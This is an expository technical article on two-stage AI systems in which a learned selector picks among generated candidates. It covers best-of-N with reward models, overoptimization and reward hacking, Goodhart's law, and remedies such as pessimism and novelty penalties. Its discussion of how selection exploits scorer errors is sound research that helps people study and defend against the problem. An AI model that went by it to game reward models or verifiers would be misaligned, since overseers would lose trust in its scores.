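# Learned selectors and the blind spots of candidate generators

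## How a generator and a selector divide a decision

Many AI systems make decisions in two stages. A generator produces candidates, such as draft answers, pieces of code or robot movements, and a selector picks one. The selector is usually a learned model trained to score each candidate, and the system acts on the one with the highest score. This arrangement is popular because it can improve a system without retraining the generator. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in three will usually solve it at least once in ten attempts, so a selector that can identify the successful attempt lets the system solve the problem reliably.

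In the simplest case, a user asks a chat assistant for a polite note declining a wedding invitation. The language model writes sixteen drafts. A reward model, a second network trained on people's judgements of which answers are better, scores each draft, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The language model is the generator and the reward model is the selector. This procedure is called best-of-N, where N is the number of drafts. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a short algorithm in which the N samples are drawn independently.

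A robot putting an apple on a plate can work the same way. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a policy as the generator. The policy is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, and it proposes up to 75 short movements. The selector is a verifier that runs each movement through a physics simulator and scores the predicted result, half for safety and half for progress on the task. The robot carries out five control steps of the highest-scoring movement, and the process repeats. The verifier is a simulator with deliberate errors rather than a trained network, so the researchers can compare its scores with those of an error-free copy.

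In the third case, the generator narrows a set of existing options without writing new ones. An office assistant has to move a meeting, and its software includes tools for searching, creating, updating and deleting events and for notifying guests. *ToolMenuBench* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) studies filters that decide which tools a language-model agent can see at each step. The filter is the generator, because it fixes the available options, and the agent is the selector.

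In all these systems, the pool is the set of candidates that the selector receives for one decision. The reference distribution is the distribution of the generator's output before any selection. Selection pressure is how strongly the choice follows the selector's score, and it increases with more candidates or a more intensive search.

### What "blind spot" can mean

People use "blind spot" for at least three different defects. A coverage gap means the generator never or almost never proposes some good candidates. For example, the ideal note would suggest a dinner after the honeymoon, but no draft does. A filter gap means bad candidates get into the pool, such as a delete tool on the menu when the task is to move a meeting. A scoring error is the difference between a candidate's score and its true value, as when the simulator predicts that the arm will clear a glass that it will actually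 knock over.

A coverage gap puts a ceiling on what selection can achieve. Drawing more candidates helps at first, because it brings out ones that the generator produces only occasionally, but the gains eventually stop. Researchers find the ceiling with an oracle choice, which uses the true values to pick the best candidate in the pool, as a perfect selector would. In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026), which studies models that reconstruct source code from compiled programs, the share of programs with at least one passing candidate rose steeply over the first 20 or so candidates and flattened between 60 and 80. Such a plateau does not prove that the generator could never produce passing candidates for the remaining programs. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* that a plateau reflects both true blind spots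 and solutions too rare to have turned up yet.

The oracle choice also helps to separate the generator's errors from the selector's. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) explains that if the selector must return one of the candidates unchanged, final accuracy is the share of pools that contain a correct candidate multiplied by the share of those pools in which the selector picks a correct one. If the pool holds a right answer for 80% of questions and the selector finds it in 90% of those, the system is right on 72%. A better selector can add at most eight points, and any further gain needs a better generator. *GRACE* (2026) measured the selector's accuracy on pools with a correct candidate at 86.3%, in a system that answers questions about data tables. The same selector was worse at recognising when no candidate in the pool was good, though few questions tested this.

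In Khattar and colleagues' frying pan placement task, the robot succeeded safely in almost no episodes when the predicted object positions were noisy. When a perfect verifier chose among proposals from the same policy, the robot succeeded safely in 100% of episodes. The policy was therefore proposing good movements, and the failures came from inaccurate scoring of those proposals.

Scoring errors can cause harder selection to reduce quality. Under mild selection, the score carries enough information to raise quality, but under harder selection the choice depends increasingly on the score's errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) plots this rise and fall for several reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The fall, in which true quality drops while the selector's score keeps rising, is usually called overoptimization. Khalaf and colleagues prove that under common conditions,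 which best-of-N meets, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once as selection gets harder. It can therefore also rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall first and recover later.

A filter gap, finally, should produce a rising rate of bad picks as the pool grows. Whether it does depends on the selector.

### When a fault in the pool reaches the choice

Suppose that 1% of a generator's candidates contain a fault, independently of one another, and that the selector always scores a faulty candidate above every sound one. The system then makes a faulty pick whenever the pool contains at least one faulty candidate. All N candidates are sound with probability $0.99^N$, so

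$$P(\text{faulty pick}) = 1 - 0.99^N .$$

That is 1% for a single candidate, about 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Selection alone makes a rare fault the usual outcome, since the generator is no worse at N=100 than at N=1.

If the selector's scores are unrelated to the fault, the top-scoring candidate is no likelier to be faulty than any other, so the chance of picking a faulty one stays at 1% for every N. A selector that always scores faulty candidates lowest does better, because it picks one only if the entire pool is faulty. Harder selection is therefore dangerous only when the generator has a gap and the faulty candidates also tend to score high.

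A selector that is indifferent to faults on average is not necessarily safe either. Suppose it ranks half of the faulty candidates above every sound one and the other half below. Faulty and sound candidates then have the same average rank, so comparing average ranks would not reveal a problem. But the choice depends only on the top of the ranking, where faulty candidates are over-represented.

| How the selector scores faulty candidates | N=1 | N=10 | N=100 |
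|---|---|---|---|
| Always highest | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Half highest, half lowest | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| Indifferently | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Always lowest | 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, derive a general version for soft selection, in which a candidate's weight grows exponentially with its score. Write $\hat{J}$ for the score, $J$ for the true value and $\eta$ for the selection pressure. Then

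$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[J] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(J, \hat{J}),$$

where the subscript means that each candidate counts in proportion to its current weight. True value rises exactly as long as score and value correlate positively among the candidates that selection already favours. The identity holds whatever $J$ measures. Set $J$ to 1 for a faulty candidate and 0 for a sound one, and the left side becomes the change in the rate of faulty picks: zero if fault and score are unrelated, positive if they go together. In the half-and-half case the covariance can start at zero, and it turns positive once the weight shifts towards high scores.

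The robot verifier's results fall somewhere between the rows of the table. Khattar and colleagues saved all 75 candidates for a large set of decisions and scored them using noisy object positions. Their rule discarded every movement that the verifier predicted to be unsafe and chose the remaining one with the most progress. It picked an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when choosing from the first five candidates and in 161 when choosing from all 75. This rise is clear but modest compared with the worst case of the 1% example, where going from 5 to 75 candidates multiplies the rate of faulty picks by almost eleven.

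Selection still reduced safety violations overall despite the verifier's errors. With the original weighted score, across 60 task settings and three kinds of verifier error, the share of episodes with a safety violation fell from 10.3% at N=1 to 9.1% at N=75. A perfect verifier cut it to 4.5%, so the errors removed most of the benefit. In some tasks, they made selection increase violations. When the verifier simulated an arm that responded too weakly to commands, violations in a banana-placing task rose from 40% of ten episodes at N=5 to 80% at N=50.

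### Why the top score misleads

A selector tends to overrate what it picks, even if it is not biased towards any fault. In auctions, this effect is called the winner's curse. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins, and that estimate is usually too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same holds for decisions in general. People who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

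When three options are equally good and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 options the figure is about 2, according to the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The effect weakens when the options really differ, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put the average overestimate at 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and at 0.07 when they lie three apart. The original article understated the first figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error. The standard remedy is to combine each estimate with a Bayesian prior before choosing, which pulls uncertain high estimates down.

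The winner's curse is mainly a problem for forecasts. The top-scored candidate may still be the best choice, but its score overstates its value. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that selection has helped, even if the model is highly accurate on test data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no placement could beat a random one. Standard methods, which use the same predictive model to choose placements and to estimate their benefit, reported employment gains of around 60%. The paper also shows that using separate data for choosing and evaluating may not help, because a model can have biases that are small on ordinary cases but large on the unusual ones that optimization tends to select, and a second model of the same type can share those biases.

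The wider principle is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants. Causal Goodhart involves an intervention that changes how the measure relates to the goal, and adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. The regressional and extremal variants require only selection, so they apply most directly to a selector and its pool.

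In regressional Goodhart, the score is the true value plus noise, and a high score is partly merit and partly luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. For a normally distributed true value $X$, independent normal noise $Z$ and score $\hat{X} = X + Z$, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the expected true value behind a score $\hat{x}$:

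$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X}=\hat{x}] = \mu_X + \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Z^2}\,(\hat{x} - \mu_X - \mu_Z) .$$

Here $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma^2$ is a variance. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score corresponds to half a point of true value. Because the fraction is never negative, harder selection does not make the choice worse under these assumptions, though it does make the score more misleading.

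An actual decline needs a further explanation, usually extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes the choice into a region where the old relation between score and value no longer holds. Suppose longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data. The model then rewards length without limit, and strong selection picks answers that are longer but no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes most of the decline in its experiments to failures of this kind. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two possible causes. The learned relation may have been an approximation that fitted only the ordinary range, or the relation itself may change at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design speed.

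The two variants are less distinct than their names suggest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the score as true value plus an error term, and finds that the harm depends heavily on the shape of the error's distribution. Normally distributed errors do little harm. But if the error has a thicker power-law tail than the true value, very large errors are common enough that, among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value. A curve that rises and then falls is therefore evidence of scoring error, but does not by itself show which kind.

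### Two stages with different aims

Developers usually build the generator and the selector for different objectives. The generator is often built to imitate demonstrations or to produce plausible or relevant candidates, and the selector for aims such as task success or human approval. Some difference is intentional, since a selector that merely repeated the generator's preferences would add little. The difference becomes a problem when the generator's training supplied something that the selector's score leaves out and that makes a high score harder to reach.

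When a robot works near a person's hand, a movement that passes too close to the hand may bring the object to its goal sooner. A score that measures only progress tends to favor dangerous movements, unlike the indifferent score in the 1% example, because the fast movements are often the dangerous ones. Khattar and colleagues separate this case from prediction error. They call an unsafe pick "accepted" if the verifier predicted the violation but the progress score outweighed it, and "missed" if the verifier predicted no violation. Accepted picks result from the weights the designers chose and can occur even with a perfect simulator. Only the missed picks, which are the ones counted in the figures of 95 and 161, are scoring errors in the simulator's predictions.

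In the calendar example, the mismatch begins with the generator, a keyword filter that shows the agent tools whose names and descriptions overlap with the request. A request to move a meeting matches most event tools, although the agent may first have to search for the event. More generally, Suresh Babu and Iyer point out that a relevant tool can still be premature, unnecessary or unsafe at the current step. If the filter shows such tools, it has a filter gap. If the request's wording doesn't match the one tool the agent needs, the filter also has a coverage gap, but neither gap determines what the agent does with the tools it is shown.

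How often real systems meet the remaining condition is an empirical question. Answering it requires measuring whether the generator's faults are more common among the candidates a selector scores highest than in the whole pool, and whether harder selection makes them even more common.

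## Best-of-N with a reward model

Best-of-N is a convenient case to measure, because the generator stays fixed and a single number, N, sets the selection pressure. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that produces a single number. It learns scores that reproduce people's choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ at

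$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter here, and best-of-N needs even less, because it uses only the ranking.

Best-of-N depends on how the reward model ranks exceptional answers, but the model's training pairs consist mostly of ordinary ones. Suppose developers collect 90,000 pairs by drawing both answers at random from the generator. About nine of those pairs (one in 10,000) will have both answers in the top 1% for their prompt. But with N=100, the chosen answer comes from that top 1% in 63% of cases.

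### How far selection moves the output

Researchers usually measure selection pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the system's output and the reference distribution. For best-of-N, a short calculation gives its value. Let $u$ be an answer's percentile in the reward model's ranking of the generator's output, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Before selection, $u$ is uniform. The best of N draws lies below a given $u$ only if all N draws do, which has probability $u^N$, so the percentile of the chosen answer has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the new density divided by the old one, which is 1 everywhere:

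$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du = \log N + (N-1)\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log u\,du .$$

The last integral equals $-1/N$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With natural logarithms, this is 1.84 for N=16 and 3.62 for N=100. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. It does not depend on quality, so a reward model that ranked answers arbitrarily would move the output as far as an excellent one. The density also never exceeds N, so best-of-N cannot make any answer more than N times as likely as it was before.

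### The 2022 measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how quality changes along this scale, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then used the proxies as selectors and treated the gold model's score of the chosen answer as that answer's true value.

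Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed a simple curve. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and the generator's average score set to zero,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

The coefficient $a$ is the initial gain per unit of distance, and $b$ determines how fast the losses build up. Quality peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this form after seeing results up to N=1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to N=60,000.

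The experiment produced no universal best N, because the peak depends on the reward model. A smaller $b$ moves the peak outwards, and $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. More training data also helped, although proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. To see what the curve implies in practice, suppose that quality peaks at N=100:

| N | KL | Share of the maximum gain |
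|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 86% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 56% |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten or so drafts, and the losses build up slowly. On this curve, it would take about five million drafts for the selected answer to be no better than a single unselected one. A developer who uses ten times the best N therefore loses little on average, though results on individual prompts can still be bad.

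The gold model evidently makes scoring errors too, as one of the paper's examples shows. The prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With N=10, the proxy chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With N=100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With N=30,000, it chose an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The measured decline is a growing disagreement between two reward models, and the paper acknowledges that its setting leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

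### Coverage, and why large N can fail

The fitted curve describes one family of models. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, looked for guarantees that hold for any generator and any reward model. They compare the system with a hypothetical policy $\pi^\star$ that gives good answers, and they measure how well the generator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ covers those answers by an average density ratio:

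$$C^{\pi^\star} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The ratio compares how often each policy gives a particular answer. A larger coverage coefficient means worse coverage. If the generator solves a problem in one attempt out of three, and $\pi^\star$ gives only correct solutions, in the same relative proportions as the generator, the coefficient is 3. If the generator succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the coefficient is 1,000. The coefficient is infinite if $\pi^\star$ gives an answer that the generator never gives, which is a complete coverage gap.

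With the paper's scaling, the coefficient $C$ gives the chi-squared distance as $D_{\chi^2} = \tfrac12(C-1)$. This distance limits how much scoring error a selection rule can pick up. If the reward model has mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the generator's ordinary output, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average absolute error on answers from any policy $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}$. For best-of-N, the density $Nu^{N-1}$ gives a coefficient of $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about $N/2$. The error bound therefore grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, while the KL divergence grows only as $\log N$. At $N=100$ the KL divergence is 3.6 and the chi-squared distance is 24.6, so a modest KL divergence offers little protection against large errors on a few answers.

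Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall of best-of-N against $\pi^\star$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C^{\pi^\star}}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the range of the reward. The first term shrinks as more drafts make it likelier that the pool contains a good answer. The second grows as more drafts bring in answers that the reward model overrates.

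They also construct cases in which best-of-N loses about as much as the second term allows. In a simplified version, ordinary answers are worth 1 and score 1, while one answer in N is worth $\delta$ less but scores slightly above 1. The mean squared error is then about $\delta^2/N$, and best-of-N picks an overrated answer 63% of the time. With a mean squared error of 0.0001, $\delta$ is 0.1 at N=100 but 1 at N=10,000, so in the second case the system usually returns a worthless answer. The reward models in these two cases would do equally well on a test of ordinary answers.

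Large N "provably" leads to reward hacking (high scores without real quality) in the sense that, for every large N, some reward model with a small average error fails badly. The proof does not imply that a particular reward model will fail, and in several of the experiments accuracy kept rising with N.

### What pessimism guarantees

Huang and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism as a remedy. The method limits reliance on very high scores, which may be misleading, by maximising the expected score minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared distance from the generator. The algorithm draws N answers and uses their scores to compute a cut-off $\lambda$. It then considers the answers in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to $\max(\hat r - \lambda, 0)$, where $\hat r$ is the answer's score, and returns the first one it accepts. Answers below the cut-off are never accepted, and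 above it the probability grows only in proportion to the margin, so the algorithm doesn't always return the top-scoring answer.

With the right $\beta$ and enough samples, the guaranteed shortfall is of the order of $\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}\varepsilon^2}$, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a better order. Best-of-N with an ideal N can guarantee only a shortfall that scales with $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 0.046 instead of 0.01, before constants. For any fixed $\beta$, the guarantee also does not weaken as N grows. Quality can still fall with N, but not below the guaranteed level. Developers have to tune $\beta$ because its ideal value depends on the coverage coefficient and the reward model's error, which they rarely know.

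The experimental gains depended on how good the reward model was. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, with Mistral-7B as the generator and N=8,192, best-of-N with OASST, a weak reward model, lowered accuracy by 12% relative to a single answer, while pessimism with the same reward model raised it by 4%. With ArmoRM, the largest reward model in the study, plain best-of-N raised accuracy by 64% and pessimism raised it by 53%. These comparisons favour pessimism, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ but left N at 8,192. They report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well.

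### Why win rate changes the verdict

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-N more favourably. Their paper keeps the basic set-up of the earlier one, which Block co-wrote, but measures success by win rate instead of expected reward. Win rate is the probability that the system's answer beats a fresh answer from the generator, with ties counting as half. The paper also uses pairwise comparisons to measure the reward model's error, which is the share of random pairs of ordinary answers that the model puts in the wrong order. A pair counts as half an error if it is tied in only one of the two rankings, the model's or the true one.

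If $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ denotes that share, the win-rate shortfall of best-of-N is, up to logarithmic factors, at most on the order of $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ plus the part of $\pi^\star$'s probability that exceeds about N times the generator's. Sriraman and Block prove that no other method using the same samples and scores can guarantee a substantially smaller shortfall. Best-of-N with a well-tuned N is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

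The two results are consistent because expected reward measures how much better one answer is than another, while win rate measures only which is better. Suppose the generator's usual answers have a reward of 5. Answers with rewards of 6 and 100 both beat them every time, so a system that returns the first and misses the second loses 94 points of reward but nothing in win rate. As Sriraman and Block point out, the earlier proofs of suboptimality rely on rare answers that have large effects on expected reward but barely change the win rate. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so it discards information about their size that is useful for expected reward but not for win rate.

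Win rate is arguably the natural measure when all the training data are comparisons, since comparisons contain little information about absolute value. But it is a poor measure of rare disasters. If a system gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a hundred, those answers lower its win rate by at most one percentage point, however harmful they are. Expected reward is a better measure in such cases if someone can quantify the harm.

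For tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, the two measures coincide up to a constant factor, and both papers find well-tuned best-of-N close to optimal. Huang and colleagues' main experiments used such tasks, so those results cannot settle the dispute. Their one open-ended test, with 128 questions from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, was too noisy to tell the methods apart. Sriraman and Block argue their case only mathematically.

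Too large an N still hurts when performance is measured by win rate. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that draws N answers, keeps the top 1/M by score, and returns one of those at random. With N=1,000 and M=20, the system picks at random from the 50 highest-scoring answers. Selection pressure then depends on M, and drawing more answers only makes the cut-off more precise. Developers still have to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain more common where a decline at large N is not a concern.

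### Comparing the remedies

A remedy should do better than drawing fewer answers, which takes less compute. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds the best N. It needs a one-time sample of answers with both the reward model's scores and true values. The true values could come from a stronger judge that is too expensive for everyday use. The search is easy because true quality changes direction at most once as N increases.

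The same algorithm can tune soft best-of-N, which applies the soft selection from Bakshi and Bose's identity to the pool. It gives answer $i$ the weight $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the answer's score percentile. At $\lambda=0$ the pick is random, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. The search temperature in robot planners plays a similar role. At the best interior setting of $\lambda$, true value and score percentile have zero covariance among the selected answers, consistent with the identity.

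Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They added an artificial error so that, among the top-scoring answers, true value fell as the score rose. When the error affected the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N at the same N, starting at about N=50. A smaller N would also give part of that advantage. In a second test, small reward models were trained on a larger one's preference labels, in some cases with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Tuning avoided the decline there too. When a reward model's scores conflicted with true quality throughout, the best setting was $\lambda=0$, which ignores the reward model.

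*From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. The researchers train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for the generator's typical answers. The prediction error tends to be larger for unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of it from the score. The researchers trained the predictor on GSM8K alone, with OASST as the reward model in testing. They also tested it on two harder sets, MATH-500 (more advanced mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (other kinds of reasoning). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and, after the arrow, at N=512.

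| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the combined rule beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N by 3.3 points. On the other two sets, however, the system did better when it ignored the reward score and picked the most familiar answer. Part of the method's success on those sets comes from reducing the influence of a reward model that was misleading on these problems, as soft best-of-N does at $\lambda=0$.

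The type of familiarity also matters. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network lowered accuracy on GSM8K at N=512 from 81.0% to at most 74.9%. A predictor that reproduced the features more accurately worked slightly worse, apparently because it predicted the features of unusual answers too well to flag them.

Developers can also train an ensemble of reward models, for example from different random starting points, and use the average or lowest of their scores. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model then loses its advantage if the others score it normally. Ensembles don't correct errors that all the models share, such as a bias toward long answers that comes from the human comparisons. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Khalaf and colleagues likewise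 describe the results of such remedies as mixed and note their extra cost.

### Are the exploited answers rare?

The declines in these experiments came from scoring errors, not from a shortage of good candidates. On BIG-Bench Hard at N=512, selecting by the penalty alone gave a correct answer for 22.1% of the problems, so at least that share of the pools contained one. The reward model picked a correct answer for only 1.7%, so scoring errors reduced accuracy by at least 20 percentage points. A coverage gap may still explain why accuracy was low under every rule.

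It is harder to establish whether the generator rarely produces the *bad* answers that win, partly because "rare" has two meanings. Every winner is rare by score, whether it is good or bad, since the chosen answer's average percentile is N/(N+1), or about the 99.8th percentile at N=512. The usual explanation of reward hacking depends on the stronger claim that the winning bad answers are improbable as texts and unlike those on which the reward model was accurate.

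Best-of-N selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most N, so a type of bad answer that is selected 10% of the time at N=512 must make up at least about 0.02% of the generator's output, or one answer in 5,000. The type therefore can't be extremely rare, but it could still be a small minority of the output, and each individual text in it could be very improbable.

The novelty penalty provides some evidence for the stronger claim. In one GSM8K example, a long wrong answer had the highest reward score of 1,000 candidates but fell to 996th place once the penalty was applied. The network behind the penalty was trained on the generator's own answers, so its large prediction error suggests that this answer was unusual for the generator. But prediction error does not measure probability, and the answer also left out the required format for the final result, a mistake that a generator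 might make quite often. The evidence is weaker on BIG-Bench Hard, because the network was trained only on answers to school mathematics problems, and an answer familiar to it could have been unusual for the generator on that task.

We can learn little about rarity from the success of the other remedies. Huang and colleagues' framework allows a method to look up how probable each answer is under the generator, but their pessimism algorithm uses only the scores. So do soft best-of-N and Sriraman and Block's variant. If a pool contains a common phrasing and a very improbable one with equal scores, all three methods give them the same chance of being selected. Their proofs place damaging errors on rare answers because that is the worst case, so the proofs are not evidence of where real reward models err.

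*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared generators of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Selection improved the larger generator's answers less, since they were better to begin with. But quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This suggests that the decline in quality after the peak depended more on the reward model than on the generator's weaknesses, though two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule.

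A direct test would compare the generator's probability for the wrong answers that win at each N with its probability for losing wrong answers of similar length from the same pools. Length matters because each additional word lowers a text's probability. Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers per prompt, enough for this comparison, but the distributions they plot are of reward scores for correct and incorrect answers to a single GSM8K problem. ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so a large enough N would always lead to a correct choice on that problem. If the winning wrong answers were less probable than the losing ones, a penalty on improbable texts would address the cause. If they were equally probable, ordinary samples from the generator could reveal the reward model's fault, and developers could correct it with more comparisons of such answers.

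## Choosing among generated patches and solutions

Researchers can check software patches and mathematical solutions against hidden tests or known answers. When a system fails, they can see whether the pool of candidates included a correct one that the selector did not choose.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. Each task consists of a code repository and an issue description, and a patch is correct if it passes tests hidden from the selector. GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model working as a coding agent, generated eight patches per task in independent attempts.

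The selector combined two kinds of prompted language model judges. A critic received the issue and one patch, and answered yes or no to whether the patch fixed the issue without breaking anything else. A comparator received the issue and two patches, and picked the better one or declared a tie. A patch's position in the prompt often biases a language model's choice, so the comparator compared every pair in both orders, and a patch won only if it was picked both times. In the best version, five critics voted on each patch, and the system discarded patches with no yes votes and returned the remaining patch with the most pairwise wins.

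Comparators are useful because critics often can't separate the leading candidates. On GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems, solutions tied for the critics' top score in 56% of pools of two and 93% of pools of eight. With eight solutions, critics alone reached 62.8% accuracy and comparators reached 75.5%, while an oracle would have reached 83.6%.

### Three sources of failure

Suppose a task takes a single decision, with $k$ candidates, $m$ critics per candidate and $r$ comparator votes per pair. Each critic rejects a bad candidate with probability at least $\beta$ and never rejects a good one. Given one good and one bad candidate, a comparator prefers the good one with probability at least $\tfrac12+\sigma$, so $\sigma$ is its edge over a coin toss. If repeated judgements are independent, then

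$$P(\text{failure}) \le B + R_k + k^2 e^{-\beta m - 2r\sigma^2}.$$

The first term, $B$, is the blind-spot floor, the probability of a case in which the generator has no chance of proposing a good candidate. $R_k$ covers finite-sample misses, in which the generator could have proposed a good candidate but didn't in $k$ attempts. The last term bounds selection error. A bad candidate passes all the critics with probability at most $e^{-\beta m}$ and then avoids losing to a good one in the vote with probability at most $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$, and there are fewer than $k^2$ pairs of good and bad candidates. If a task takes several decisions in a row, the bound grows in proportion to their number.

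More samples reduce only $R_k$. If the generator succeeds with probability $q$ per attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-q)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows if $q$ is positive but stays at 1 if $q$ is zero. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the generator solves 70 with probability 0.9 per attempt, another 10 with probability 0.02, and the last 20 never. On average, 28.5 tasks will have no good candidate after 8 attempts, 27.2 after 16 and 20.2 after 200, and the number never falls below 20. The bound on selection error also grows with $k$ unless the system adds judgements.

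More samples also do not show which candidate is good. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a generator that proposes several options equally often, all but one of them good. The bad option differs between cases, but the generator's output looks the same, so a selector cannot learn which option to avoid from any number of samples. It needs other information, such as test results or knowledge of the task.

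In theory, repeated votes are guaranteed to make up for a weak comparator only if its edge holds for every pair. Under that condition, with eight candidates and no critics, an edge of 0.40 requires 21 votes per pair to bring the selection term below 0.1, and an edge of 0.04 requires about 2,000. The paper reports average edges of both sizes, the larger in competition mathematics and the smaller on SWE-bench, but an average edge does not ensure an edge on every pair. If a comparator consistently mistakes a particular flawed patch for a sound one, extra votes only repeat the mistake. The SWE-bench results are consistent with such errors. Without critics, accuracy was 76.16% with three votes per pair, 76.19% with five and 75.89% with fifteen.

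Real critics also reject some good patches. Requiring yes votes from all five critics, instead of at least one, lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 76.0%.

### What limited the system on SWE-bench

A single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the 500 tasks. With eight patches to choose from, the selector solved 76.4%, and a perfect selector would have solved 79.0%, only 2.6 percentage points more. The selector failed on 118 tasks. For 105 of those (89%), none of the eight patches was correct, and for the other 13 the selector passed over a correct one.

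Sunkaraneni and colleagues summarise the selector's performance as oracle-gap recovery, the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{selector} - \text{single attempt}}{\text{oracle} - \text{single attempt}} = \frac{76.4 - 67.0}{79.0 - 67.0} = 78.3\% .$$

This measure is stricter than the selector's success rate on pools that contain a correct patch. That rate was 97%, but a random pick from those pools would have succeeded 87% of the time, because many of them held several correct patches. Recovery depends on the baseline, though. The 67.0% baseline came from a separate run, while an average of 68.4% of the patches in the pools were correct. Using 68.4% as the baseline gives a recovery of about 75%.

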